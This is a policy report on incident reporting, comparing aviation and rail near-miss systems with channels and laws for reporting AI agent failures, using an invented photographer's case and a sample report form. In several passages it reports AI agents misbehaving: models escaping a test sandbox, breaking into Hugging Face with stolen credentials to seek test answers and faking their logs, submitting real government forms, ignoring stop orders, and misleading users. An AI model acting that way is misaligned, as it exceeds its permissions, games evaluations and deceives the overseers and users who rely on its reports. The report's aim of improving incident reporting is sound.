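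Some pilots misunderstood Bond's proposal. John O'Donnell, the president of the airline pilots' union, thought it would let the FAA use people's own reports to build a case against them, which Bond had not proposed. British doctors later made a similar mistake about the evidence against Bawa-Garba. A confusing rule can discourage reporting even if it is generous.

Later in 1979 the two sides compromised on a narrower waiver. It protected only the person who had filed, and only if that person had no earlier violation since the programme began. Eisenbraun expected several people to start filing about the same incident, because a colleague's report no longer protected them. Suppose two aircraft with two pilots each come too close while one controller is watching. One report would have protected all five people under the old rule, but the new rule gave each of them a reason to file, so the number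 of reports could rise without NASA learning of any more incidents.

### Fifty years of rising counts

Bond's critics feared that weaker immunity would damage the system. In the late 1970s NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, although the system's designers had expected 2,000. By 1997 it was receiving about 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The number of reports evidently kept growing after the FAA narrowed the protection, though duplicate accounts of the same incidents may explain some of the growth.

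The total passed 500,000 around the system's 25th anniversary in 2001, according to NASA's *ASRS*. It has now passed 2.3 million, and a typical month brings more than 10,000 reports. February 2026 had fewer, and the table compares it with a month from NASA (1996).

| Who reported | March 1996 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airline pilots (including air taxi pilots in 2026) | 1,815 | 4,695 |
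| General aviation pilots | 637 | 1,418 |
| Air traffic controllers | 83 | 266 |
| Cabin crew, mechanics, military staff and others | 33 | 2,467 |
| Total | 2,568 | 8,846 |

Nearly two-fifths of the increase came from the groups in the last row, who hardly used the system in 1996. Flight attendants alone sent 1,302 reports in February 2026. These groups may have become more willing to report, but they may also have heard of the system or found it easier to use. In 1979 an advisory committee found that few people outside professional flying and air traffic control knew enough about the system.

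A rising total can also hide a fall in one group. Controllers wrote 44.5% of the first 14,000 or so reports, or at least 170 a month. In March 1996 they sent 83, although the system was receiving several times as many reports as before. One month is a small sample, but the difference is large. The 1979 compromise may have discouraged controllers, because their reports no longer protected the pilots and colleagues they described. The government also dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers in 1981, which may have contributed to the fall.

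### Denmark's law of 2001

Before 2001, Danish pilots could report incidents, but the authorities could release their reports to the press on request, and prosecutors could use them. In August 2001 a new law made reports from pilots and controllers confidential and barred prosecution based on them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, the law also made it an offence to break that confidentiality.

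Denmark told other countries about the results in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. In the first two years, reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. The aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and about 870 (24%) concerned air traffic control, including a kind of event that nobody had previously reported to it. Many reports described situations that could have put an aircraft or vehicle on a runway at the wrong time, and the authority and other organisations took action.

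The Danish law that protected people who reported also made reporting compulsory, so a pilot who had been safer keeping quiet before August 2001 was breaking the law by doing so afterwards. The authority also introduced separate forms for flight, technical, airport and air traffic reports, which probably made it clearer what people should report. Danish officials credited all these changes together, and their figures can't show how much each one contributed. The figures do show that a duty to report can coexist with strong protection. Without that protection, frightened people might meet the duty by writing as little as possible.

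The air traffic control figures are especially hard to interpret. If controllers had no comparable way to report to the authority before, the jump from almost no reports to hundreds would mainly reflect the new reporting system. The rise of more than 75% in flight reports is better evidence because pilots already had a reporting system. Growth in air traffic is unlikely to explain that rise, since European traffic shrank slightly after the September 2001 attacks.

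Denmark's move to stop disclosing reports to the press is the closest parallel for AI agents. Someone who tells a vendor that an agent deleted a folder faces no prosecution but might worry that the story will leak. No Danish figures show what confidentiality would have achieved without the ban on punishment.

### Prosecutions and suspended programmes

Prosecution, unlike immunity, should discourage reporting. In December 1998 an airliner taking off from Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport had to abort its takeoff because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Dutch prosecutors later charged three air traffic controllers. Safety specialists often say that controllers reported fewer incidents afterwards. That is plausible, and FlightGlobal argues that elsewhere in Europe, too, controllers who fear punishment will not dare to report honest mistakes.

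The size of the fall in Dutch reports and the reason for it are harder to establish. Controllers may have stopped reporting out of fear or to protest on behalf of their colleagues. A protest would probably end with the dispute, whereas fear could last for years. Monthly report counts from before and after the charges, and from a neighbouring country, would help to tell the two apart.

In the United States, many airlines run their own Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the airline, the union and the FAA reviews employees' reports. In 2008 several of these lapsed, including the one for pilots at American Airlines, after managers and unions failed to agree about discipline. The unions preferred having no programme to having one they distrusted, which shows how seriously pilots take the threat of punishment.

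The suspensions are a poor test of what individual pilots would do, though, because a closed programme receives no reports from anyone. Pilots could still report to NASA's ASRS, so a researcher might compare how many reports it received from pilots at the affected airlines before and after the suspensions. A rise would suggest that pilots wanted to report but no longer trusted their employer. If the number stayed flat, most of the reports that pilots used to send their airlines were probably lost.

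### Railways: reports and accidents

The American rail system went further than the others by measuring accidents. In February 2007 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, announced that workers at Union Pacific's yard in North Platte, Nebraska, could report close calls without punishment from their employer or the government. According to SMART Union's *UP inaugurates close call project*, two rail unions had asked for the programme. Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak also took part in the trials. NASA now runs the reporting system with the FRA, under the name Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS).

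In the railroad trials, workers had 48 hours to report an event. A team of workers, managers and Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) staff then looked for its causes and recommended changes. According to the FRA, the railroads were also supposed to track the results of those changes and tell employees about them. Many hospital staff, by contrast, say they never hear what happened to their reports.

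At one trial site, the Federal Railroad Administration found that derailments caused by human error fell by 41% and decertifications by 31%. Engineers who break certain safety rules are decertified, which means they temporarily lose the right to drive trains. Safety+Health's *'Close call' reporting system improves safety for railroads* describes another of the agency's evaluations, in which derailments at one company fell by about 15% and all nine measures of safety culture improved.

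The decertification figure is the weakest of these results. C3RS protects workers from decertification if they report an eligible event in time, so decertifications could fall even if people broke the rules as often as before. Derailments are better evidence because they are hard to hide and a worker's report does not undo them.

Even so, other things could have reduced derailments. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, describes C3RS as one of four approaches to safety culture that came out of an FRA programme between 1998 and 2012. If a trial site was also using another of them, it would be hard to tell which had helped. The early trials also overlapped with the recession of 2008 and 2009, when American railroads carried much less freight. That would reduce the number of derailments, but not necessarily the rate per train.

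The importance of a 41% fall also depends on the number of derailments it is based on. If a site went from 17 derailments to 10, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in eight. If it went from 170 to 100, chance would be very unlikely to explain the fall. Sites that had recently had a bad year would also tend to improve without any new programme.

Despite these problems, the rail evaluations are better evidence about safety than the aviation counts. They measured something people wanted to prevent and found less of it. They can't show how much of the improvement came from protecting people who reported, because the joint teams and the repairs they recommended could have helped even if workers had never been afraid to report.

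The Federal Railroad Administration's newer *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial at one of the large freight railroads. The evaluators collected information from safety managers and review team members to document how the railroad was setting up the programme and to suggest improvements. They did not set out to learn whether accidents fell, so the evaluation will not settle the matter.

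### When more reports do not mean more safety

The aviation changes are evidence about reporting, but not about accidents. Accidents could fall after a good reporting system is introduced, but better radar, newer aircraft or improved training could also reduce them. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a country as small as Denmark could go years without one under either set of rules.

Even a simple change in procedure can make counts hard to compare. In 1985 the FAA changed how it handled reports of near midair collisions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Safety* (1987) compares the figures from before and after in a separate section. A sudden rise in reports after such a change might alarm passengers even if near collisions had not become more common.

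A fall in reports is equally ambiguous. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, found that monthly reports from members dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that winter weather had raised the early figures and that operators had become safer, but it acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part.

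More reports also help only if somebody has time to read and act on them. In the first quarter of ASRS, NASA issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or one for every 11. In February 2026, it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, or one alert for every 246 reports. The early reports may have exposed obvious hazards that airports soon fixed, or many of today's reports may describe the same events. Limited staff may also be a reason. Before retiring in 2018, ASRS director Linda Connell told InvestigateWest that the program's funding had been flat since 1997. Experts looked at every report within three days, but only 20% received full processing, which included a summary for the public database.

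In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had reported close calls between helicopters and airliners there for years. The National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, published in November 2026, concludes that the FAA and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed long-standing weaknesses in how they managed such risks. Some of the hazards remain nearly two years after the crash.

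## Where a person can report an agent failure today

Someone whose AI agent has deleted files has no single place to report it. Vendors have feedback buttons, a few organisations run public databases, and a few governments have set up portals, but the government portals are meant for disasters. An American pilot who makes a mistake, by contrast, can send one form to NASA and get back a dated receipt.

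Suppose a wedding photographer in Oakland, California, asks an AI agent to tidy a disk, and it deletes the only copies of 3,000 pictures. She loses about $20,000 in refunds and unpaid work. Nobody is hurt or has committed a crime. In December 2026, she could report the loss to several places, but only the vendor is likely to reply.

### The vendor

Any customer can send a complaint about anything to the company that made the agent. In Claude Code, a feedback command sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including any code in it. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, the company kept these transcripts for five years, so a user who sends one promptly need not worry about the log being deleted after 30 days. But the transcript may contain clients' names and whatever else the agent read. Anthropic also stated that year that it separated feedback on its chatbot from the user's ID before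 using it, though it can change that policy.

Feedback buttons usually bring no reply. A support desk or company forum is more likely to bring one, although the Google user who lost a week's work got only an apology and a request to file the bug somewhere else. On a public issue tracker such as GitHub, other users can read the report and add their own cases. The report appears under a username, and the photographer would have to remove her clients' details from the log herself.

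Some companies also run safety bug bounties, which pay outsiders for flaws they can demonstrate. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects. The photographer would earn nothing for a deletion that happened once and that she can't reproduce. Still, bounties show that people can be proud to report a flaw, at least if they are experts who found it on purpose.

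Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was. Users may also not know which company to tell. Crane's mishap involved Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, so a complaint to one might not have reached the other two.

California requires developers of the largest models to publish a way for people to contact them whenever they release a new one, but it doesn't require them to answer. Wei and Heim note that a Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to open channels for users to report problems. The regulation also requires providers to publish a time limit for replying and to tell people the outcome. On paper, people in China therefore have a stronger right to an answer than people in California.

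### Public databases

Anyone can submit an incident or near miss to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide which submissions to publish. Submitters can withhold their names, but this gives them limited protection because every entry is based on third-party reports. If the photographer has told nobody about the deletion, she would probably have to post about it or find a journalist before the editors had anything to cite. She would then face the ridicule that anonymity might have spared her. The OECD's monitor is based on news articles, so it is even less useful to someone who wants to avoid publicity.

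MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. It collects reports of attacks and accidents involving AI systems, removes identifying details and shares the reports within a group of member organisations. This process is closer to NASA's, and the scheme suits a company's security team. A photographer is unlikely to have heard of it, and if she did report a failure, other photographers would never see her warning.

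Wei and Heim also argue that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that neither industry nor government has committed to these databases. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. Its editors can't make a vendor hand over a log, so even an accepted entry about the photographer might contain little more than her description.

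### California's threshold

California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It told the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this "results in death or bodily injury" (weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's output)
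- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer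 or user.

An agent that kept deleting after the photographer told it to stop might well count as evading a user's control. Her pictures could count as property, since the law includes intangible property. But her loss is too small to qualify, because reaching the required amount would take more than 50,000 losses like hers in a single incident. The fourth definition concerns deception of the developer, so it doesn't cover an agent that misleads its user about whether files are recoverable, as Lemkin's did.

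This leaves a gap for failures that are small for each person but widespread. If a faulty update did the same to 60,000 photographers in one night, the total loss would be $1.2 billion. The state might want to know quickly, but each photographer would know only about her own $20,000 loss.

The photographer could still try the portal, which members of the public can use to submit incidents confidentially, according to the Cal OES web page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires a report to include the date, a short description, whether the developer was using the model internally, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. She could not truthfully give such reasons. Cal OES "shall review" developers' reports but only "may review" those from the public, and it has no duty to reply to her.

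Her confidentiality is also less secure than a pilot's. The law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, but a deletion arguably isn't such an incident, so the exemption might not cover her report. The office may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, it must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, but the law doesn't list the reporter's privacy.

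### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

A much larger event has already fallen short of California's threshold. In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test area to the internet. They moved from machine to machine until they got out, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

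At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

KQED attributes the result partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But in the text, that exclusion appears only in the fourth definition and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, and Mission Local reports that some agents faked parts of their own activity logs. So someone could argue that the fourth definition applied, but state officials evidently disagreed. The other three definitions didn't apply, because nobody was known to have died or been injured and no one had suggested a billion-dollar loss.

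One agent emptying one photographer's disk falls far short of the law's threshold if hundreds of agents can break into another company without meeting it. The photographer's agent had her permission to use the disk, harmed nobody else and stayed on her machine.

California has invited the public to report AI incidents, but its threshold is so high that almost no member of the public could recognise an incident that meets it. Anyone outside a developer would struggle to know, for example, that a model had deceived the developer's monitors. A high threshold does help to limit the number of reports. NASA's analysts fully processed only a fifth of aviation reports in 2018, and an emergency office that invited every complaint about lost files might overlook one about a weapon. In November the Governor of California published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework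 is getting even stronger* (2026), that include expanded incident reporting, but they are not yet law.

### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act, whose rewritten text appears in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, uses the same four definitions with small differences in wording. Its reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), closely follows California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can report under it yet.

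| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Developer's deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Reports from the public | The office "may review" them | The office "may review" them |
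| Annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

The new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), got its first full-time employee only in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) dates the opening of its portal to 10 November, initially for large developers to register. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

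An injured user cannot sue under the act, and large developers can still argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. That is an ordinary legal defence, and sometimes a fair one, but a user's admission that they had no backup could help the company's case.

DIGIT may consider additional reporting requirements for developers that would promote safety and transparency, under a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no case of an AI agent escaping a test environment has yet clearly met the definition that all three states use.

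### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum value for property losses, so a European photographer could argue that hers was serious, but the argument would probably fail, since Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether even the Hugging Face breach qualified. OpenAI reported that breach anyway, and the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

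The duty to report belongs to the developer. If the photographer emailed the vendor about her pictures, the vendor would decide whether to tell EU regulators. She could complain to a national authority if she had grounds to think a company had broken the act, but an agent's mistake is not in itself a breach.

A separate rule, Article 73, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national regulators. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until December 2027. Even then, an agent that tidies disks would not normally count as high-risk.

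### The White House process

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process for laboratories. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

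The guidance sets a far lower threshold than the states do. An agent causes what the guidance calls a "super intelligence control incident" if it does something important that nobody told it to do and thereby weakens the controls its operator had set up to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also covers near misses, which *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies as a gap in state and EU rules.

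One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

The incident with Yue's inbox would be a good candidate under a definition like this, because her agent ignored her order to wait and then her orders to stop. But the guidance concerns agents in training and evaluation, and the process is for laboratories. Anthropic therefore has a way to report a near miss inside the company to the federal government, but a deletion on a customer's computer gets reported only if Anthropic decides to pass it on.

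Even companies may lack a proper address for a report. Fischer and Presta note that when OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

### Rules based on the size of the developer

Both state laws determine whom they regulate partly by computing power and revenue. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Matias and Zhang argue in their October memo on New York's law that such thresholds can't account for agents.

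A small model with permission to delete a disk can destroy as much as a large one, and may be more likely to misread the instruction. Matias and Zhang also cite a University of Toronto demonstration from June 2026. In it, models that anyone can run locally powered a worm, a program that spreads between computers, and adapted its strategy as it spread. Because developers may never hear about failures of such models, Matias and Zhang would collect reports along the whole chain of deployment. Crane's case supports this, because Railway, which made neither the agent nor the model, knew the most about what had happened to his backups.

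They also think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for handling conflicts of interest. They worry that training can reward models for misleading people who test them or investigate incidents. If so, the photographer shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation when she writes her report.

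California's legislators set the thresholds to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, and acknowledged that smaller developers' models might need legislation later. A three-person start-up would find it hard to meet a 72-hour deadline. The thresholds also make sense for the harms the laws mainly address, since a model's ability to help design a weapon probably depends more on its size than its ability to delete a folder does.

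Changing the size rule alone, however, would do little for the photographer. The developer who lost 48,000 files in September was using a product from Anthropic, which is surely large enough to be covered, but the harm was too small to qualify. Matias and Zhang's criteria of autonomy, setting and tools would bring more systems under the law. To hear about most agent mishaps, the state would also have to accept reports of smaller losses.

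### Whistleblowers and people who report themselves

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they work for a developer and are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The developer may not punish such a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

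Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. Hospital staff often say they never get this kind of response to their reports, and the act does not require anything similar for members of the public.

New York's attorney general has a whistleblower portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes it as open to employees and others with information about possible violations. The photographer could use it if she discovered that a company had broken the law, but not simply because its agent had deleted her pictures.

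Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people who expose them, and courts can order an employer to stop or pay compensation. The photographer works for herself, so nobody can fire her. She may fear that strangers will laugh at her or that clients will leave, and an order against an employer would not prevent either.

Whistleblower laws may not protect an employee who reports their own mistake. Suppose a hotel clerk's agent wipes the booking system and the clerk tells the manager. SB 53 wouldn't help because it restrains only frontier developers. The general whistleblower law probably won't help either, because the clerk has reported their own error rather than a violation by the hotel. If the hotel had broken the law, for instance by failing to secure guests' data, the clerk might gain protection for reporting that, but the hotel could still try to discipline them for the deletion.

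ASRS gives some protection to pilots in the clerk's position, but no known law does the same for users of AI agents. A government could offer users immunity from its own penalties, but few users face any. The clerk's protection from dismissal would have to come from the hotel or from employment law.

### Missing counts

No known published figures show how many reports of agent mishaps individuals have submitted through any of these channels. Cal OES gives no count on its portal page. Vendors don't routinely publish totals, and incident databases list only the events their editors accepted, so their entry counts don't show how many people wrote in. NASA, by contrast, publishes monthly counts of aviation reports by the reporter's occupation.

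California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027. It must contain anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, but it does not have to separate the public's reports from developers'. If 1,000 people reported deleted files and the office set all the reports aside, the summary could accurately show no incidents. The attorney general must publish a separate summary of covered employees' reports, so it may be easier to learn how many insiders made reports than how many users did.

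Few other countries have better arrangements. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information about 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

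## Norms and channel designs that could keep reports coming

Designers of reporting channels for AI agents are likely to start from aviation's reporting systems. In August 2026 a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), to which members would report agent incidents. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's system for pilots. But SAFE is for organisations, and a person whose agent wiped their disk at home has less in common with a pilot than a company does.

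### Which lessons carry over from pilots and nurses

Immunity, probably the best-known feature of the aviation system, would do little for most agent users because they have no licence to lose. A few do risk penalties. If an agent strays from its task and probes another company's servers, the vendor may close the user's account and the user's employer may discipline them. Vendors and employers could promise not to penalise people who report promptly. For everyone else, confidentiality is the feature worth copying, because it lets people admit to something embarrassing without clients or strangers finding out. It also helps if people trust whoever receives the reports, as pilots trusted NASA more than the FAA.

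Pilots also share years of training, and their unions told them about NASA's form. A wedding photographer may not know whether her agent malfunctioned or did what such agents always do, and she has no union to tell her where to report, so the product itself has to show her. The form's questions should mainly cover things she could have seen. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose does this fairly well. It has people describe what the system did, leaves causes for a later question, and accepts "unknown" as an answer about dates. NASA's practice of phoning people with questions should be even more useful with untrained reporters, because they are more likely to leave out something important.

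Hospital research suggests that a good manager can make a ward more open about mistakes. The same should be true of a team of programmers who use agents at work, and perhaps of a small forum with active moderators. On X or in a large Reddit community, nobody has that kind of authority over the people replying, so the realistic option is to let people report privately first and have someone else publish the warning later without naming them.

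Someone who posts about an agent may sell a competing product, want followers, or need customers to believe that a supplier was at fault, as Crane did. These motives don't make the account false, but a reporting form should include a question about them. Hospitals have little reason to include one on their forms, because nurses, like pilots, rarely make money from a good incident story.

Agent users have one advantage because the software can record every command with the time it ran. A user who is upset or has forgotten the details can attach the log, so the form can be short. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. The analogy is good, but investigators use flight recorders mostly after accidents, whereas NASA collects people's accounts, mostly of flights that landed safely. Those accounts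 can include what a person wanted or feared, which a log often can't show.

### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues recommend that a report include:

- the relevant parts of the activity log, with private information removed
- the exact versions of the model and the system around it, so that investigators can group similar cases and try to reproduce them
- settings that affect the output, if they aren't sensitive
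- the name and version of each tool, what it allowed the agent to do, and what information it could reach

They want this information because the same visible failure can have different causes, each needing a different fix. The photographer's agent might have had poor instructions from its developer, which they call a system factor. Misleading file names would be a contextual factor. If the names were clear and the agent misread them, they would call the misreading a cognitive error, though they don't assume that agents think as people do.

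Few photographers could supply all of this, but most of it is already on the computer. The following report is invented and assumes that the product fills in the technical fields and replaces folder and client names before the user sees the form.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Initial report, 3 December 2026 | Product |
| Reporter | User, self-employed; willing to answer questions by email | User |
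| Agent | Desktop agent, version 4.2.17; model version of 18 November | Product |
| Request | "Tidy this disk and remove duplicates. Keep all the originals." | Product |
| What happened | The agent deleted 3,012 photographs that were not duplicates | User |
| Tools and permissions | File manager and command line; could delete anything on the disk; approval prompts off | Product |
| Log extract | 14:05 listed Folder A and Folder B; 14:06 compared file names but not contents; 14:06 deleted 3,012 files from Folder A; 14:07 displayed "Duplicates removed" | Product |
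| Backups | None | User |
| Harm | About $20,000 (estimated); nobody hurt | User |
| Suspected cause | Unknown; two cameras may have given different pictures the same file names | User |
| Commercial interest | None | User |

An engineer could act on this report without knowing who the photographer is, for instance by making the agent compare the contents of files before it deletes any. The report also includes two facts that would draw scorn on a forum: she had no backups and had turned off the approval prompts. The product fills in the second fact, so she doesn't have to decide whether to confess it. However, she should see the whole report before submitting it, and some people will abandon the form when they see the line about the prompts.

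Sidhu and colleagues' template requires the reporter's first name and surname but not their contact details. A form for agent mishaps would be better if it required contact details and made the name optional, since an engineer with a question needs a way to reach the reporter more than they need the reporter's name.

Removing names may not be enough either. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from anonymised data. If the log gave the date and place of a wedding, a determined reader could probably find the couple.

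### Six choices in designing a channel

A channel can take reports anonymously or confidentially. Confidential reports allow follow-up questions, but the reporter has to trust the recipient to protect their identity from hackers, lawyers and its own marketing department. As a compromise, the channel can give an anonymous reporter a random receipt number for checking back for questions, though some people will lose the number or never return. An anonymous report about an agent may need no follow-up if it includes a good log extract, so being unable to ask questions matters less than it does in a hospital.

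The next choice is whether reports go to the vendor or to an independent body. The vendor has the logs and can repair the product, but the user may also want a refund from it. An independent body usually can't see the logs or repair the product, but it is easier to trust and can compare products.

FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, tries to spare people the choice of recipient by sending one report to several. Its designers audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that researchers often don't know where to report a flaw, or fill in several forms for the same one (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). One recipient is often too few because a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. A single form that reached several recipients could have helped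 Crane, whose mishap involved three companies. But when FLARE-AI opened to the public on 1 July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026).

Sending a report to more places also creates more copies of any private information in it. A sensible approach would be to send the log only to the vendor and a short description to everyone else.

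A form inside the product reaches people at the moment something goes wrong and can fill in the version numbers automatically. But it is useless if the agent has deleted the product along with the user's home folder, and an agent that controls the whole screen could close the form by accident. A separate website avoids those problems and works for every product, but most users will never hear of it. Vendors could do much better. Sidhu and colleagues looked at the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that only six clearly described a reporting channel, though the other five may have channels they didn't mention there.

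What the recipient publishes also matters. People learn more from a story such as Baude's than from a statistic and are more likely to remember it, but a story is harder to anonymize, especially when the mishap is unusual. Pooled figures better protect the people who report, and can show which version of a product is getting worse if somebody knows how many mishaps go unreported.

A vendor could estimate the share of mishaps that users report to it by asking a random sample of users whether anything had gone wrong in the past month and whom they had told. Suppose it asks 20,000 people and 5,000 answer. If 150 of them had a mishap and 15 of those told the vendor, the reporting rate is about 10%. The estimate would be off if people with a grievance were more likely to answer, but the vendor could still ask the same questions every month and watch for a change. It would also learn about the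 135 unreported mishaps without waiting for anyone to post in public.

People who report mishaps also need a response. Better feedback was part of the package that raised reporting in the Australian hospital trial. Replying personally to every report would take a lot of staff time, and lawyers might remove anything informative from the replies. It would take less time to link reports to the product's list of changes, so that the photographer automatically gets a message when a new version starts comparing file contents. Even "we don't plan to change this" would be useful, because she would know that she has to protect herself. SAFE's draft would have its members publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90. An individual customer could reasonably expect something similar.

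Designers have to decide whether to exclude recklessness, as just culture does in hospitals. If an agent channel turned away everyone who had switched off approval prompts, it would lose the reports that best show what agents do unsupervised. People unsure whether they had been reckless would stay away too. It therefore makes more sense to accept all reports and withhold protection only from people who deliberately misused an agent, for example by telling it to break into someone's account. SAFE's draft takes a similar position on companies: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

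### Legal protection for reports

The most developed proposal for protecting people who report AI flaws comes from Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Its 34 authors include computer scientists, lawyers and security specialists. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes the three parts of their plan:

- a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for the people who look for them, such as doing no harm to users and protecting privacy
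- legal and technical "safe harbours", in which companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or ban their accounts
- a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every company whose product might have the same flaw and keep a public record of repairs

The proposal borrows from computer security, where companies once resented people who found bugs and now often pay them. Longpre complains that people who find an AI flaw currently either email the developer and hear no more about it, or shame the company on social media, and that neither guarantees a repair. Crane's post did get Railway to make a repair, but few users can count on that much attention.

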